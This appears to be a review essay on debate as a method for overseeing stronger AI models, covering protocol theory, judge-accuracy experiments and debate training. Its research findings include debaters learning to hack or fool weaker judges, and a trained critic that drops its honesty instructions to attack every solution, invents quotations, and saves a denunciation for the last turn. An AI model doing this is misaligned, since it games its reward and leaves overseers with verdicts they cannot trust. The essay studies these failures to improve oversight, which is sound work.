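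In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. Alice gains an amount proportional to the gap if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses that amount if she didn't. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimate. Alice also earns something at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

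Suppose Alice divides the 1,000 records into ten batches of 100. Bob can say that exactly one batch contains an error and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. By this estimate, each batch has a 90% chance of being clean, but the chance that all ten are clean is zero. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so 90% is a fair estimate for whichever batch she picks, and she gains nothing by challenging it. Bob has therefore defeated the obfuscated argument, even though nobody has found the false record.

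But Bob could make the same reply when all the records are accurate. An honest Alice would then know that every estimate was too low, yet each would be only slightly too low, and the reward for saying so would be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, in any combination, the conclusion may change with probability at most

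$$\rho \cdot \epsilon$$

for a reasonably small number $\rho$. Their example happens to be about a drug. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the majority takes a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. So errors with $\epsilon = 1/4$ can overturn the conclusion with certainty, and $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

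The 400-page file scores badly under this definition if its claim is true. Alice has to argue that no page undermines the result, and any single page could, so $\rho$ is 400. If the claim is false, Alice can answer "no" and cite one page, so $\rho$ is 1. Mathematical proofs have the same weakness as the file with a true claim, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof-checking program for those and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

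The protocol rejects a true argument when it is unstable. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a false argument still loses on average whether or not it is stable. The other conditions are also demanding, because an honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim and Bob may need considerably more computing power than Alice. The extra computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, not each one.

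An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Training may also not find a good equilibrium, even if one exists in theory. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models under these rules in *When Debate Fails*, the models didn't learn to reason truthfully.

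### How many judgements a debate needs

With unlimited debaters, the judge needs to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation of $m$ steps, this comes to at most

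$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper puts the cost at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. By its own theorems that is closer to a minimum, and longer calculations can need more.

Human judgements are also much harder than the theory's task of reading whether one step is 0 or 1, which takes no expertise. A person may spend a day deciding whether a study is sound and still get it wrong.

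*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplifies the prover-estimator rules and works out how much computation debate requires when the debaters have limited computing power. Alice splits a claim into parts and marks each one true or false. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate immediately, or picks one part to examine further.

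Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are wrong, and a paper picked at random from her 66 has a more than one in four chance of being one of them. Ten such debates would expose the lie about 95% of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, but the rules allow him to object instead.

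With $d$ levels of splitting, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can recognise is at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and five levels, this lower bound is one in 1,024, which is high relative to the size of the full tree. With 99 papers at each level, that tree would have about 9.5 billion endpoints. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives its guarantee for every question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

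Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for verdicts but uses no information about how they relate to one another. All earlier theory of debate had treated judgement that way. Cleverer rules alone will therefore not extend debate to arguments as delicate as the one in the 1,000 records example. Somebody would have to find regularities in how people judge and build them into the protocol.

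### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep an invented story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. They tried this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, allowing each player to reveal one pixel. In their illustration, the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that it is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that there should then be green above or below it too, so the liar has to invent something else. They found it extremely difficult to lie once both players knew how to play.

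They also said that the claim was empirical and might hold in some settings and fail in others. It fails with obfuscated arguments because of the debaters' limits. It can also fail because of the judge's limits, since a refutation works only if the judge accepts it. The 2018 paper had already raised concerns about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion.

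Random mistakes by the judge are a fairly mild problem, because repeating the debate averages them out. Predictable mistakes are much worse. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game always takes 91 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can then claim 78,499 primes, one too many, by counting 91 as a prime. Her count is one too high for every range that contains 91 and correct for every other range. Bob follows the recommended strategy and points to the false half each time. This leads the debate to 91, where the judge rules for Alice.

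The full computation would also have gone wrong, because a judge who tested every number below a million would still count 91. As Irving argues in the forum comment, biased judgements can spoil the large computation before debate is used to speed it up. Sometimes debate does worse than the full computation. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the judge wrongly rejects five of them, a full count still gives 61 and the right answer, but a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to one of those five and win. Alice could prevent this only by marking the five sound papers as unsound, which means predicting the judge instead of telling the truth.

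Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that systematic errors leave debate open to exploitation, because debaters more capable than their judge can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of a judge's biases *judge hacking*, and cites related work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such errors could let the dishonest side win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses of this kind in people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, they report that tricks such as needless jargon and hidden fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

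UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for debate rules that would tolerate some systematic errors, and aims only for partial protection against them. Voudouris proposes juries. Like majority votes among models, juries help when errors are mostly unrelated but can amplify a bias the jurors share.

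## How much debate helps a judge

Since 2022, researchers have measured how often judges reach the right verdict after a debate, usually with one debater assigned a false answer. A figure such as 70% means little without knowing how accurate the same judge would be using another method.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with two other designs. In *consultancy*, a single model argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge can ask it questions. In *direct answering*, the judge answers the question without help.

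For the drug trial, direct answering would measure how well the judge does after an hour alone with the file. Consultancy would measure how well the judge does when Alice argues that the drug lowers mortality and Bob isn't there to respond. If debate beats direct answering, it helped the judge. If it beats only consultancy, the judge does better with two models than with one, but may do worse with one model than alone.

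### A consultant that is wrong half the time

In most studies the experimenters assign the consultant a false answer in half the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, no better than guessing. But an ordinary assistant is right on most everyday questions and doesn't usually argue for answers it would reject, so this design can make consultancy look much worse than asking a real model for advice.

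In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Each person gave an answer, followed three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, and answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

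The consultancy average combines two large and opposite effects. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their final accuracy would be about 70%, the same as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, it would be 79%, lower than the 90% they would get by believing everything the consultant told them.

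In the study, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7 among sceptics, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The choice of baseline also explains this difference. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, while consultancy lowered the mainstream group's from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%.

Still, an overseer can't assume that the consultant is right 90% of the time, because overseers don't know how often a model is right on questions they can't check. A more persuasive model may also be harder to resist without being right more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. Using a consultant that is wrong half the time is a reasonable stress test, but it provides little evidence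 of how much debate would help in everyday use.

People also had a better sense of how far to trust their own verdicts after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate scored 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by answering "50%" every time. Consultancy scored 0.335, which is worse than that baseline.

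*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced another comparison, *double consultancy*, in which the judge gets arguments from two consultants who don't answer each other. It was the strongest of the paper's baselines, which suggests that some of debate's usual advantage comes from hearing both sides rather than from their replies to each other.

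### Debates about a text the judge can't read

In the first experiments with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave participants arguments for two competing answers to questions from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Neither one round of arguments nor two made participants more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did help on the same questions. People played the debaters in both studies, but in the second study the debaters could read the story and the judge could not.

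Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with models as debaters. People who judged debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo were right 88% of the time, compared with 76% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Quanta Magazine reports that model judges also improved, from 54% accuracy without debate to 76% with debaters optimised for persuasion.

When the judge can't see the story, debaters can help just by quoting it. A judge who hasn't read the drug-trial file learns something from almost any genuine quotation, even if the debaters reason poorly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from debaters finding evidence. A model that is far more capable than its overseer will often have another kind of advantage.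 Even when both can read the whole file, only the model may notice that the death rates leave some people out.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore included mathematics, programming and logic tasks, where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and the gains from debate were much smaller. Carro and colleagues reported that debate offered little over direct answering on such tasks, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

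### A critic for an answer the judge can see

Elasky and colleagues, writing in May 2026, removed the hidden text and the forced falsehoods. A *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it. A *critic* decides whether the solution is right and argues for that conclusion. A weaker model acts as judge and sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. They compared this setup with *open consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, both can win or both can lose, unlike in the zero-sum game originally proposed.

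The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For the verdict "right", and again for the verdict "wrong", one calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

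and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves everything is 60% accurate, but its $F_1$ is 0.75 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. This is a sensible way to penalise a judge that never objects.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
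|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Macro-F1 can overstate the benefit of debate. In the example above, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.49, well above the judge that approves everything, even though the coin-tossing judge would be ten points less accurate. A critic that merely made the judge less agreeable could therefore raise macro-F1 without making the judge more accurate. This is not the main reason for the gains here, because plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairings. The judges approved wrong solutions less often and rejected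 right ones about as often as before.

### What separated the pairings that gained

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that held for the three successful pairings and failed for the other two. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check what the critic told it, for example by running through the critic's test case, instead of summarising the disagreement and picking a side. The table's last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. For gpt-oss, this share fell from 82% to 31% when a critic took part.

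To help a judge, a critic must be better at checking solutions than the judge is, not just better at checking them than at writing them. All the methods rely on the gap between checking and writing, and every pairing had it. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems could judge 76–91% of solutions correctly. But in the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and the judge were almost equally good at checking.

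The five pairings can't show that both conditions matter, because each pairing met either both or neither. When the critic and judge were equally able, the judge would have had little to gain even if it had checked every objection. Only the strongest models were tested on the puzzles, so the effect of the task is also hard to separate from the effect of ability.

A bigger doubt is how much the judges contributed. On the successful pairings, their scores were within three points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have produced labels of about the same quality. The judges did some checking of their own, but Elasky and colleagues report checking rates only for verdicts that turned out right, so those rates can't show whether a judge would have caught a critic that was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a weaker model can use a stronger one's honest opinion,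 but much weaker evidence that the judge could cope with a critic that was trying to mislead it.

### One critique did nearly all the work

In one variant, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position. On the successful pairings, leaving out the rest of the debate changed only 1–6% of verdicts and made no measurable difference to the score. On the programming problems, for example, the larger Qwen pairing scored 84.6 out of 100 with the opening alone and 83.3 with the full debate.

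This result doesn't fit well with the theory, in which most of debate's power comes from repeated replies that narrow a dispute to one small point. One possible explanation is that a single good counterexample settles most programming problems, leaving nothing to narrow. Another is that nobody had trained these models to use the later rounds well. Either way, a shorter debate is good enough for someone who only needs labels.

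Giving the judge more arguments without a critic didn't have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own solution, the larger Qwen judge's score on programming barely changed, and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points.

### How a poor baseline enlarges the gain

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example by hand. Elasky and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt without these instructions, and a judge as large as the debaters.

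| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate scored about 84 every time, and almost all the change was in consultancy. The sceptical instructions had apparently led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when it had no critic. Half of the original 14 points therefore came from a bad prompt, and 7.3 is a fairer estimate. The last gain of 1.9 points could be due to chance.

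Consultancy can lower a judge's score compared with giving it no arguments. On a later set of mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 when given the solution without arguments, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. Debate therefore beat consultancy on these problems but did not improve on the judge's score without arguments.

Faulty answer keys can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did no better than consultancy with smaller models on programming tasks and puzzles. Elasky and colleagues later attributed much of the problem with the programming tasks to the tests that decided which programs were right. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks in the benchmark, BigCodeBench. In one task, the instructions described a range of dates that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should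 give ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved, and the benchmark counted the verdict as a mistake. Faulty tests can't fully explain the results, since the earlier study also found no benefit on the puzzles. Its judges, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, may have been too weak to use the arguments.

### People who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues warned that their judges started with no strong opinion about the stories. Real overseers often have strong opinions, as the participants in the COVID-19 study did. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and sorted people by whether their general belief about the topic was true or false. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read a debate of three short rounds between two copies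 of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

The study analysed 507 people, but its main result comes from the 92 who read one debate and then answered the same question on their own. Before the debate, 38 were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). Nineteen moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. Those with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half of them were still wrong.

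In the consultancy group of 80 participants, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Among participants who read debates, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, which left more room for improvement. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and the reading alone improved their accuracy by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48% to 59%. Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The final scores were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, and groups of this size would differ by that much about a quarter of the time even if the two methods worked equally well. Comparing how much each group changed favours debate more strongly, but that comparison depends on the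 uneven starting points.

The answer key is also open to some doubt, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no expert in the subjects checked them. For example, they count as true the general claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. They got 58.4% right. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

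In these debates, judges who were more confident were more likely to be right. Of those who were at least 75% confident, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. Confidence was not a useful signal when Liu and colleagues had one side use manipulative tricks, because the most confident judges were then right less than half the time.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models and got mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

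A model that starts with 85% accuracy already answers most questions correctly, and debate gives it a well-argued reason to doubt those answers. The people in the study started near 50%, so they had fewer correct answers to be argued out of. To make the models' starting point more like the people's, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the accuracy of three other models barely changed.

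This may not measure persuasion. The model was told to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave it good reason, so a model that keeps its false belief may be unconvinced or may just be staying in character. Among GPT-5.2 judges assigned a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate, although the same model had benefited from debate when it wasn't assigned a belief. Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar approach. Their model judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona.

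### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three, after the fact, from people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Voting improves accuracy by about as much as Condorcet's theorem would predict. If three independent voters are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Voting therefore adds roughly four percentage points to the accuracy individuals reach after the debate, and takes three times as much of people's time.

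In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who discussed the question with two models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produces the largest gains, but voting and human discussion ended at almost the same accuracy, and voting gained more because it started lower. There is firmer evidence that discussion didn't improve accuracy beyond what the debate had already achieved.

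Discussion sometimes made panels of models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% because of conformity: a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer in over half of cases, while judges in the majority rarely did. When agreement was optional, lone judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%, but Carro and colleagues varied both together, so it is unclear which produced the gain. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to any of the methods.

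### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the judge could see. Debate helped most when the debaters had read a text and the judge hadn't, and much less when both saw the same material. The judge's ability without help also matters. When Elasky and colleagues changed only the judge, most of the gain disappeared, which is stronger evidence than any comparison between different studies.

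A judge can also be too weak to follow the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives this some support. It compares debate with a format in which two consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 points better with the cooperative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. With another pair of consultants, the difference between the formats did not vary significantly with the judge's ability, so the pattern may not be general.

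People don't fit this explanation well. They presumably know much less than Claude Opus 4.5 about exotic technologies, yet they gained from its debates while the small open models didn't. Perhaps people are better at recognising a bad argument on an unfamiliar subject, or perhaps they improved because they knew so little at the start. A low starting score isn't enough to produce a gain, since three of the five commercial models that the researchers instructed to hold beliefs also started near 50% and barely changed. But those models may have known the right answers all along, so they aren't closely comparable to people who didn't.

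The contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 is also unexplained. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close in ability to the debaters, but GPT-5.2 is a newer model and should have been at least as close. Parrish's null result is also hard to explain, because Michael and colleagues used the same questions. Parrish's debates were shorter, but if one critique provides nearly all the benefit in programming, it isn't obvious why two rounds should be too few for a story.

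Part of the difficulty is that each group of researchers changes several things at once. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the way researchers have tested debate doesn't generalise to other oversight methods, and they call for a common framework for comparing them.

These experiments also differ from the debates that the theorems describe. The debaters argued in ordinary prose, without cross-examination or the prover-estimator rules. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debates of this kind. In most of the experiments, the debaters were models used as released, prompted to argue but not trained on the judge's verdicts. Training could make the honest side better at exposing errors, but it could also teach both sides to exploit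 the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw a model learn to do this when they trained it on a judge's approval without a critic.

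## Training models by having them debate

When debate is used to train a model, it should improve the model's first answer, because that is all the user will get. Kenton and colleagues discard the critique and everything after it once training ends. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not it is sound. The critic may even lie, as long as training makes the model's answers more accurate.

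Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws. An opponent that trains alongside the model should help because it can learn to expose new tricks as they appear. In such a system, people would move from judging single answers to designing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and revising the rules.

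### One training step

In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, a single model plays both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. Only the instructions differ. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. In a longer version, Alice writes a rebuttal.
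4. The judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
5. If a share $r$ of the votes goes to Alice, her reward is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$.

The training program picks one turn of the debate at random and keeps the earlier turns fixed. It samples several versions of that turn, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and uses the rewards to adjust how the model writes that turn.

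In the drug-trial example, Alice might write two summaries. In the first, she says that the drug lowers mortality. Bob cites the line in the appendix, and Alice gets two of the eight votes, a reward of 0.25. In the second, she mentions the excluded patients and concludes that the benefit disappears. Bob finds little to attack, and Alice gets seven votes, a reward of 0.875. Training makes summaries like the second more likely, so the finished model should mention the excluded patients even when Bob isn't there to bring them up.

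### Early training improved the verdict

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the first successful attempt to train debaters. The experimenters trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They assigned the answers, and one debater always defended a wrong one, so training could improve only the judge's verdicts, not the debaters' answers. During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent, made it more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

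The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training, which probably explains much of the gain. Replies seem to have contributed little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The experiment was useful evidence that training doesn't have to make debates more misleading, but it couldn't show whether a model that chooses its own answers would choose better ones.

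### A critic keeps the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues let one debater, Alice, choose which answer to defend. They compared debate with training without a critic, in which the model had learned to impersonate its weaker judge. The problems were similar to those in a high-school mathematics competition, and the judge was not trained. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

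The trend after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the model learned to fool the judge, but with one it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Stable accuracy is much more useful on tasks whose answers nobody knows, because there is no way to see when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point.

The researchers tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

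$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those but also 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are 70% accurate, but its MCC is only 0.15. If it rejected 25 of the wrong ones instead of 5, its MCC would be 0.76. The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic, but a judge with a critic kept its MCC up for much longer.

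Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only about half of each batch to train Alice. Impersonating the judge had taken 30% of a run to spread to about 90% of solutions, so at a quarter of the speed it would not have reached that level before the run ended. The higher peak suggests that the critic did more than slow training, although smaller training steps can also raise a peak. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the two effects.

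The peak figures are also less certain than they look, because they come from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

They also tried to protect the judge without an opponent. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps, which should make checking easier, lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

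Hacking is hard to avoid partly because it carries over easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on unseen problems, while the reward from the judge carried over much better. They think this is because a model may be able to exploit the same flaw in the judge on every question, whereas each mathematical skill helps on only a few.

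### The critic also learns to hack the judge

Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right. By the end he rarely did, even though his usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. His reward rose only when Alice's fell, and this influenced him more than the instructions did. In some critiques he pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped. In others he complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, or declared in capital letters that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

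In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The published runs worked because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restrains the players.

A word limit also restricts good critiques. In the drug trial, 50 words are enough to cite a line in an appendix, but perhaps too few to explain why several reasonable-looking statistical choices add up to a misleading result.

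Despite Bob's bad habits, the model could learn to recognise right answers. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy.

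This problem was worse in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The experiment trained Qwen3-30B debaters on competition mathematics, with a small Llama model as the judge. Alice's answers improved more than they did without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critics had learned to harshly condemn every solution. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single random seed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

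Answers can improve while verdicts get worse, because training compares different solutions to the same problem. If right solutions get 20% of the votes and wrong ones get 5%, the judge is rejecting most right solutions, but they still get four times the reward of wrong ones. The training signal disappears only when the critic wins so consistently that neither kind gets any votes. This may be what happened to Alice in the runs without word limits.

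Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to difficulty. The Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, and they think the experimenters capped its responses at 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Their own model was more capable and worked on harder problems, and they updated all of its parameters. These differences may well matter, but the word limits mattered too, since their own critic also took over when there were no word limits. The order of turns may matter too, because the Qwen critic always spoke last.

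### A weaker judge benefits from a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it more. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone.

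The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that one critique produced nearly all of the benefit in debates between untrained models, so later turns may be useful mainly when the judge can't do much checking itself. The quality of the debates was poor, however. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and Alice responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

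In another test, Alice had instructions to answer wrongly. At first she obeyed, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. With the weakened judge, this happened even when Bob also had instructions to mislead the judge, although he kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than a habit from earlier training.

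### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, tested a stand-in that requires no training. It generates 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and the judge scores every resulting debate. The program then imitates training by favouring the turns that scored well. If it draws $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$ and keeps the best, it selects the one ranked $k$-th from the bottom with probability

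$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With $N = 50$ and $n = 10$, the top solution's chance of being picked rises from 2% to 18%. Reversing the ranking in the same formula favours the most damaging critiques. Generating the debates costs about $500 per problem, but afterwards the researchers can vary the pressure on each player separately.

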